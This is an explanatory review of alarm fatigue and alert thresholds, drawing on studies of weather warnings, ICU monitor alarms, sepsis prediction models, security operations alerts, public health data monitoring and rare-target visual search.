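LeClerc measured decision quality by expected cost, so that luck with the weather did not matter. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting had an expected cost of $5,000 times the probability of freezing. Participants rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. The compliance score compared how often people's decisions matched the advice with how often the control group's decisions would have matched it, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference. In each cell below, the first figure is for advice alone and the second is for advice with a probability.

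| Threshold | Expected cost per night | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,084 / $1,028 | 2.29 / 2.38 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| 20% | $1,050 / $991 | 2.42 / 2.83 | 1.11 / 1.20 |
| 30% | $1,033 / $994 | 2.69 / 2.77 | 1.10 / 1.23 |
| 40% | $1,042 / $997 | 2.57 / 2.94 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

At the 20% threshold, showing the probability saved $59 a night, about 45% of the cost above the $920 that perfect decisions would have cost. Compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20, a statistically significant increase. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Raising the threshold to 30% without showing a probability saved only $16 a night, left compliance almost unchanged and raised trust slightly. None of these effects of the higher threshold was statistically significant.

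Trust was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. People who saw probabilities and whose advice used the 40% threshold gave the highest trust rating, although that advice missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights and would have cost the most to follow. An operator who chose a threshold by asking users how much they trusted the alerts could easily set it too high.

The experiment supports stating probabilities more strongly than it counts against reducing false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% lowered the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%, a difference participants may not have noticed. No forecast gave more than a 51% chance of freezing, so no threshold could have made the advice reliable. A monitor that better distinguished freezing nights from others could cut false alarms much further without missing more freezing nights, but the experiment did not test one.

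Even with probabilities, people did not decide very well. Salting every night would have cost $1,000 a night, which beats every group that had advice alone and is only $9 worse than the best group. (The analysis left out participants who did salt every night, because they may have been trying to secure the minimum prize.)

Seeing a probability can also make people too relaxed about unlikely dangers. In LeClerc's earlier experiments with a similar task, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, but people who saw the probability salted less often in those cases than people who saw only the temperature. This is a serious concern for tornadoes, because the chance that one will hit a particular house is low even during a true warning. A percentage may need to come with clear advice on what to do.

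### The cost of a higher threshold

The Weather Service seems to have tried the other remedy, issuing fewer warnings, after the tornadoes of spring 2011, one of which killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri. Bewley and colleagues report that false alarms then fell slightly, but forecasters also warned of a smaller share of tornadoes and gave less notice. The researchers could not establish the cause but cite research suggesting that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning.

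Simmons said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that reducing false alarms had merit, because tornadoes are more likely to kill where false alarms are common. But if the 2009 estimates are right, shorter notice would cancel much of the benefit.

Warnings for strong tornadoes seem to have worsened less because of the change. Tornadoes in the top three of the six strength categories average 44 a year, and the service has met its lead-time goal for them since 2008. The decline may therefore have led to fewer deaths than the overall hit rate suggests. But the service has no data on how people respond to its warnings, so nobody can say whether the change improved the public's response.

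False alarms also waste people's time when everyone obeys them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004. Smaller warning areas reduce this time and spare people false alarms without requiring forecasters to ignore any storms.

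The official false alarm ratio can discourage forecasters from issuing small, precise warnings. According to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Examining warning practices for QLCS tornadoes*, some forecasters issue one large, long warning along the whole front of a line of storms, which counts as a single false alarm if no tornado forms. Several small warnings for the most suspicious parts of the line could count as several false alarms, although they would disturb far fewer people.

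### Warnings with probabilities

Experiments with tornado maps also support stating the probability. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared the Weather Service's current plain outline with five formats that included probabilities. People who saw probabilities understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the warning more. But colour-coding led to several misunderstandings, so the design of a graded warning matters as well as its accuracy.

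NOAA is starting by giving probabilities to its own forecasters. In its May 2025 reply to Bewley and colleagues, the agency said it was working to add them, as recommendations, to the software forecasters use to write warnings. That could make warning decisions more consistent between offices, even if the public still received an on-or-off warning.

Tornado forecasts may also come much earlier. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 Accomplishments Report* (2026) describes the Warn-on-Forecast System, which uses computer models to predict severe storms and can give up to two hours' notice of a tornado. The Weather Service began using it as a demonstration in 2025. That March, forecasters with access to it alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado.

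Earlier tornado warnings may not help the public if they look the same as today's. Black and Ashley (2011) cite a study by Simmons and Sutter that found lead times of up to about 15 minutes reduced casualties, but longer ones were associated with more deaths than no warning. One possible reason is that people decide the warning was false when no tornado soon appears. An early message that gives a low probability and says when to expect an update might prevent this. It would also suit first responders, who can call in staff and check equipment long before it makes sense for a family to take shelter.

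## Hospital alarms and sepsis predictions

A nurse in intensive care may hear an alarm every few minutes, while a household might get only a few tornado warnings a year. The nurse can usually check an alarm by looking at the patient, though that may mean leaving another patient. Many hospitals now supplement bedside monitors with machine-learning systems that search patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

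### A month of alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That was 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

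Four nurse scientists then judged whether 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms were true. They had seven electrical traces of each patient's heartbeat, and often blood pressure or oxygen readings as well. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false, though the share varied by type:

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (heart quivering, not pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
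| Ventricular tachycardia (dangerously fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, so the average is less typical than it looks. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

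Many of the true alarms also needed no treatment. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from a patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drugs, and all 12 were life-threatening. Counting false alarms, about one in 320 ventricular tachycardia alarms signaled a sustained emergency.

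Better settings and software could have prevented many of the alarms. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the irregular-heartbeat alarm into a silent message. The patient with 5,725 alarms had a weak signal in some traces, so the monitor missed heartbeats. Another trace showed the heartbeats clearly, but the software did not use it.

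Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not measure how nurses responded. They do describe a death, publicised in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped. Nobody on duty recalled hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. That is plausible, but they inferred desensitisation from the number of alarms and a bad outcome, as investigators did in the Washington Metro accident report.

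Alarm numbers are still high in newer studies. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, so most would have stopped before a nurse could reach the baby.

### Do nurses slow down?

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to see whether alarms change nurses' behaviour. They filmed 40 sessions, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras recorded the patient, the monitor and every door and window through which a nurse could look in.

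The researchers called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were correct but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, the figures were 39% and 1%. Most of the intensive care alarms were therefore correct but not actionable, like air traffic controllers' nuisance alerts.

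Bonafide and colleagues then selected the alarms that could signal an emergency and sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Time to answer half | Time to answer three-quarters |
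|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response was ten times slower after 80 or more useless alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The ward figures look more like nurses answering some alarms promptly and leaving others than like nurses becoming numb to the sound, which would probably slow all their responses. However, 58 alarms from a handful of children are too few to be sure.

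Alarm fatigue would explain the association, but so would other things. A nurse busy with another patient lets alarms pile up and is also late for the next one, so slow responses may cause the high counts. A nurse who has found the same loose sensor five times also has good reason to expect it again, but that expectation would not slow the nurse's response to the child in the next room. As the researchers acknowledge, their sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were.

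They were able to adjust for such things in a larger study published in 2017. This time they filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical unit. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. Several other factors did:

| Factor | Adjusted median response | Comparison |
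|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min for others |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family |

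Most of these differences make sense if nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to matter. A parent in the room can call for help, and a child who has already needed treatment may need it again. Bonafide and colleagues propose this explanation, and *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) likewise reports that nurses use clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond. The effect of caring for more patients suggests that workload also matters.

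The effect of experience is harder to interpret. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) attributes slower responses partly to chronic alarm fatigue, which could build up over years even if the last two hours make no difference. But experienced nurses may also respond more slowly because they are better at recognising alarms that can wait. The 2017 study did not include intensive care, where the earlier association had been clearest.

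Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the 2017 study were actionable, or one in 235. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives the recording time as 551 hours, or about 21 alarms an hour. If a nurse spent two minutes on each, one child's alarms would take up 43 minutes of every hour. A nurse with three patients could not do that for all of them, so nurses have to choose between alarms. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' "intuition was correct", and no child came to harm because of a delay. But the study included only 100 children, so it could easily have missed a rare case of serious harm.

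Researchers also measure alarm fatigue with questionnaires, but they have not agreed on a standard measure, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 German nurses and found that those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly greater fatigue than those who worked fewer. If fatigue grew steadily with exposure, the nurses who worked more days should have reported more of it, though a survey this small would miss a modest difference.

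### What cutting alarms has achieved

An experiment could show whether frequent alarms slow nurses' responses by reducing the number of alarms on some wards and timing how quickly nurses respond to those that remain. Trials so far have reduced alarms but have not timed the responses.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes a US study in which staff widened the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. Alarms that required no action fell by 43% with no reported loss of safety, though the study did not assign units at random.

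*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of eight wards in a children's hospital. Staff on four of the wards met briefly each day to discuss the patients with the most alarms. In 62% of the discussions they agreed on a change, most often to stop monitoring the child or to monitor only when the child was asleep or unsupervised. Over the next day, alarms fell by 135 per patient-day among the patients discussed. They also fell by 38 among high-alarm patients who were not discussed, probably because the researchers had selected them when their alarms were unusually frequent. The difference, 97 alarms per patient-day, is the better estimate of the discussions' effect.

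The wards as a whole did not become quieter. Staff discussed an average of only 0.85 of each ward's roughly 17 patients per day. Removing 97 alarms a day for each patient discussed lowers the ward average by about five per patient-day, too small a change for this trial to detect. Most nurses would hardly have noticed a difference, so the trial could not have tested whether quieter wards make nurses respond faster, even if the researchers had timed them.

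A recent trial went further, though with alarms for falls instead of vital signs. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 Melbourne wards that used alarms to tell staff when a patient at risk of falling got up. At randomly chosen times, each ward either cut back its use of the alarms or tried to stop using them. Hospital representatives decided beforehand that the alarms were worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days.

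Wards that cut back on alarms had 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days, and the upper confidence limit of 2.00 was just inside the margin. Wards told to stop using alarms had an estimated 0.90 more falls, with an upper limit of 3.68. That limit was outside the margin, so the alarms could still have a worthwhile benefit. Staff did not always follow the plan, and wards told to stop were free of alarms in only 29 of 45 monthly records.

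Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 52% of these alarms were false and nurses outside the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive. A patient can fall in much less time than that, so hospitals may lose little by using fewer of these alarms. The trial doesn't show whether staff responded faster to the alarms that remained.

### The first Epic sepsis model

A sepsis prediction is meant to come hours before an emergency, while antibiotics can still prevent the worst damage. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The company developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

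Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The AUROC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, as Physician's Weekly (2021) reported. Applied to 1,000 hospitalisations, these rates give:

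| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 23 | 47 |
| **No sepsis** | 157 | 773 |

The hit rate, called sensitivity in medicine, was thus 33%, and the PPV was about 13%, or one true case for every eight patients flagged. Yet Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported that clinicians would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case. Both figures can be right. One in eight applies if clinicians evaluate each patient once, at the first flag, and count sepsis at any later point in the stay. The figure of 109 applies if they re-evaluate patients every time the score is above the threshold, looking for sepsis that begins within four hours. A doctor who responds to each alert as it comes would find cases at a rate much closer to one in 109.

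Even the true flags often came too late to help. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated with antibiotics in time. That is about five of the 23 true flags in the table, so the alert might have improved treatment for only about one in 37 flagged patients.

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about when sepsis begins. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards reflects the doctor's own suspicion. Including these orders can improve a model's measured accuracy without giving anyone a useful warning.

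HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that calibration was also poor. Correcting the probabilities would not have been enough to fix a model with such a low AUROC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts were confirmed

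The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had a better reception. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Henry et al., 2022) examines its use at five hospitals. The system flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Doctors and other clinicians able to prescribe treatment evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, so about a third of all alerts ended with a clinician agreeing that the patient probably had sepsis.

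A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14% and 18%. Henry and colleagues found that patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly also had their first antibiotic order almost two hours earlier.

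Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, so we can't conclude that heeding the alert saved about one patient in 30. They probably confirmed alerts fastest when the signs of infection were obvious, and patients with confusing symptoms may be harder to treat however clinicians respond to the alert. Some clinicians would already have suspected sepsis and been about to order antibiotics. A ward with enough staff to answer alerts promptly may also give better care in general.

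An invented example shows how large a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to produce the whole result. Suppose the alert has no effect, and 12% of patients with clear symptoms die, compared with 22% of those with unclear ones. If 77% of the promptly confirmed patients had clear symptoms, but only 44% of the others did, the death rates would be 14.3% and 17.6%. That is a large imbalance to remain after adjustment, so the alert may well have a real benefit. But these data can't show how much of the 3.3-point difference is due to that benefit.

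Random assignment deals with this problem because clinicians have no say in which patients get an alert. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. Wards switched on a sepsis alert at randomly chosen times. The alert used a simple rule based on blood pressure, breathing rate and alertness, with no machine learning. After adjustment, patients on wards with the alert had a 15% lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days. This is much stronger evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, though the result can't be credited to TREWS, which used different alerts in different hospitals.

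### Timing, evidence and responsibility

TREWS may have been more accurate than Epic's first model, but the 82% and 33% figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different hospitals, thresholds and definitions of sepsis. The Michigan study compared scores with later diagnoses, whereas the TREWS studies recorded what clinicians did.

Clinicians likely took TREWS seriously in part because of the timing of its alerts. When an alert comes after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the doctor has nothing to do in response. After a run of such alerts, people could learn to ignore a system even if every alert were correct.

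TREWS also showed clinicians which measurements had set off the alert. A doctor could compare a falling blood pressure or an abnormal blood test with what else was known about the patient. A score of 8 out of 100 alone gives a doctor much less to check. Drivers in Lees and Lee's study had a similar advantage when they could see what had triggered a warning.

Responsibility for alerts also differed. TREWS prompted a clinician who could order treatment to record a judgment on each alert, so the hospital could see which alerts nobody had answered. Hospitals with Epic's model designed their own procedures. When several people can see an alert, each may assume that someone else will deal with it.

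Some evidence suggests that the procedure matters even when the model is mediocre. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested Epic's first model in a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital. For half of them, the system put a flag in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial can't show how much the flag and the pharmacist each contributed, because it tested them together. But a pharmacist can prepare the drug and call the doctor, which makes the alert harder to overlook. The model may also have worked better in the emergency department, because sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to detect than sepsis that develops in a patient who is already ill.

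### Epic's revised model

The Michigan result applies to a model that Epic has since replaced. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) dates the second version to November 2022 and says that each hospital system trains it on data from its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

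Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | AUROC | PPV per patient | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
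|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new model outperformed the original at every site. At the same hit rate, the original's PPV was only 7% to 14%. The new model's performance dropped only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a key blood test. For the cases it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, so those alerts could give them new information.

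The chance that an alert is correct still depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The threshold scores also suggest that calibration differed between hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts.

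The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model cannot give reliable predictions in the first hour without a particular blood test, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had not had the test. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Some of the measured accuracy may come from clinicians' reactions to the alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old model.

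The researchers found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. They suggest having a nurse check flagged patients at the bedside, or using the score to put patients on a watchlist. A watchlist needs only four to eight alerts per sepsis case, because sepsis at any time during the stay counts, and a patient listed by mistake receives little more than some extra attention. The researchers did not measure whether clinicians responded more readily to the new model's alerts or whether fewer patients died.

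## Alert queues in computer security, public health and airport screening

Security analysts, public health reviewers and airport screeners spend their whole working day looking through cases for the rare one that matters, whereas nurses answer alarms between other duties. The analysts check alerts about possible break-ins to computer networks, the reviewers check odd figures in disease data, and the screeners check X-rays of luggage.

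### The arithmetic of intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000) calculated how accurate an intrusion detector must be for its alerts to be worth a person's attention. The example is a small site with one security officer and computers that log a million records a day. If each event leaves about ten records, the detector classifies 100,000 events a day, of which perhaps two are intrusions. The table assumes that the detector catches both.

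| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alerts a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, the share of alerts that are real (the PPV) falls only to 58% at the strictest setting. The false alarm rate therefore affects the PPV far more than the hit rate does.

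Axelsson expected a low PPV to teach the officer to distrust and ignore every alert, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. Nobody had tested this in computer security, and Axelsson relied on research from power stations and factories. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), an earlier version of the argument, adds the security folklore that the best time to get past an ordinary electronic alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

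*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested part of the prediction. Its 51 participants played junior analysts and judged 50 alerts about users who seemed to have logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. They could pass each alert to a senior analyst or dismiss it, and they got no feedback. For one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and for the other, 86% were false.

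The group with more false alerts took about 40% longer. The median participant in each group caught around 85% of the true alerts. But in the group with more false alerts, only 33% of the alerts that the median participant passed on were true, compared with 80% in the other group. Most of this drop comes from the mix of alerts rather than worse judgment, though the paper treats it as a loss of accuracy. The average scores imply that people wrongly passed on roughly 23% of the 43 false alerts in the group with more of them, and 28% of the 25 in the other.

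Participants had to decide on every alert in a session of about an hour, so the experiment could not show whether they would eventually stop looking. It could also have missed a moderate drop in detection, because each person in the second group saw only seven true alerts. That group's average hit rate was 69%, against 78% for the first.

### Correct alerts that need no action

Earlier interviews had found security analysts fairly unconcerned about false positives, which puzzled Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022). For *99% False Positives*, they surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks, and interviewed 21 analysts, engineers and managers at seven centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives. The 99% in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who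 added that the team still had to look at them all.

The interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant has happened, from what one of them called "benign triggers", in which the detector finds what its rule describes but there is a legitimate reason for it. A rule may flag an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps for an old system. At one centre, a flood of unusual network traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. A customer of another centre sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command for deleting data, so each sale set off an alert for an attack.

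Benign triggers still count as false alarms, but they need a different remedy. Raising the threshold does little when the match is already perfect. The detector needs information about the organisation, such as which machines run scheduled scans or which customer sells tables. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) favours writing more specific detection rules over adding "end of pipe" software to sort the alerts afterwards.

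*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) covers 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, failed attacks made up at least 27%, and only 0.01% were connected with successful attacks.

The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine. At the higher figure, all nine would have had about two seconds for each alert if they had reviewed alerts for eight hours a day. But an automatic system has handled some of the alerts since 2020, and analysts don't need to notice every true alert, because one attack can set off many. In November 2021, an intruder who got in through a badly configured database set off about 1,100, mostly by using the captured server to attack other machines. Analysts could not have detected four of the period's 11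 successful attacks from network alerts, so a system that produced fewer alerts but missed more attacks would also have been a problem.

Analysts seem to judge alerts better than they can explain them. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts six cases built from real alerts at their own security operations centre. The analysts' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. More expert or confident analysts did not give better explanations. Perhaps the analysts relied on recognising familiar kinds of alert, a method that is quick and usually right but may not work for a new kind of attack. A study of 12 people and six cases is too small to confirm this.

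Incentives also affect what analysts do with an alert. Some of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for outside customers, and they described pressure to report anything suspicious so as not to look incompetent or risk a fine. Passing on a false alert is the safe choice for these analysts, but the customer then has to investigate it.

In 2013, attackers installed malware at Target, a US retailer, to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a malware detector Target had bought months earlier for $1.6 million raised a high-risk alert. The company's security team in Bangalore passed the alert to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but security staff had turned that function off. Many centres do the same, because an automatic response to a false alarm can interrupt the business.

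Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that Target's team may have been sceptical of the alert. If so, the scepticism was misplaced. The detector's general record was a poor guide to this alert, because alerts that a colleague has examined and passed on are much more likely to be true than unchecked ones.

### A ranked list instead of a threshold

Public health reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University stopped using alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes their research group, Delphi, which collects figures on cases, hospitalisations and deaths from across the United States. Three reviewers check up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors.

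Delphi first tried a standard method, in which software raised an alert whenever a new figure was more than a set number of standard deviations from its recent average. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Grouping them did not help much, because nobody knew in advance which grouping would keep the important ones visible.

The reviewers abandoned the alerts and looked through charts by hand for 120 weeks, guided partly by what they had heard in the news. They typically found one or two events per session but missed others, especially in small regions and in data that the screen did not show first. This was a serious failing because users of Delphi's data wanted every region to have a chance of being checked.

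Besides having too many alerts, reviewers could not tell whether uninteresting ones meant a calm day or badly set thresholds. The thresholds needed constant adjustment because disease levels and reporting practices kept changing. If an engineer adjusted them to match what reviewers expected, the system would tend to catch only the kinds of event reviewers already knew about.

Delphi replaced the threshold with a ranking. Its method scores each data point by how far it departs from normal, on a scale that allows comparison across diseases and places. Reviewers start with the highest score and work down until the entries no longer seem worth their time. If the top entries are uninteresting, the rest probably are too, so reviewers can tell when a day's data needs little attention.

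Ranking needs good discrimination but not calibration. If a change in reporting doubled every score overnight, a fixed threshold would trigger far more alerts, but the ranking would stay the same.

For 30 weeks, Delphi ran the ranking as a plain list of charts. It then added filters, maps of where high scores clustered, and a history of each score, and tested this full system for three months. With the full system, reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session. They recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand.

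The paper's abstract describes the 54-fold gain as an improvement on alert-based methods, but the comparison is with the manual search that reviewers turned to after abandoning alerts. With the better interface, reviewers were five times as fast as with the bare ranked list, or six times according to the paper's conclusion. These figures imply that the ranking alone made reviewers about ten times as fast as they were with manual search, and that the interface accounted for the rest of the gain.

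The quality of the records does not seem to have fallen. Reviewers corrected none of their records during the trial, compared with at least three corrections over a similar period with the bare list. They also began to record wider patterns, such as repeated rises in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico. But the trial had only three reviewers, who used the versions one after another, so practice and changes in disease levels could explain some of the gain. The trial also measured events recorded per minute rather than the share of events found, so nobody knows how many the reviewers still missed.

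Ranking has its own limits. A reviewer who reads the top 50 entries each day is in effect using a threshold that moves so that exactly 50 cases pass. If 80 entries deserve attention, at least 30 go unread. A broken detector still produces a full list, so its failure may be harder to notice than if alerts suddenly stopped or surged. Ranking also suits a daily review better than a danger that needs a response within seconds, because each case has to be ranked against others.

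### Missing rare targets

People can examine a case carefully and still miss what they are looking for. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a tool in cluttered pictures, rather like X-rays of bags. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in this study missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

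Missing a target in a screening image is different from a guard looking away at the wrong moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a screening image stays visible until the searcher moves on.

According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, which lowers both their hit rate and their false alarm rate. They also decide sooner that nothing is there, after looking at fewer objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that in some circumstances people get into the habit of answering "absent" and do so too quickly. They can catch some of these slips if they are allowed to take back their last answer.

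Some reluctance to report rare targets is rational, just as it can be rational to ignore an alert with a low PPV. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and only 1% of images contain a target, a searcher should report one only when the evidence is more than 99 times as likely with a target present as without one. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the searcher should report a target whenever the evidence is more likely with one present than without.

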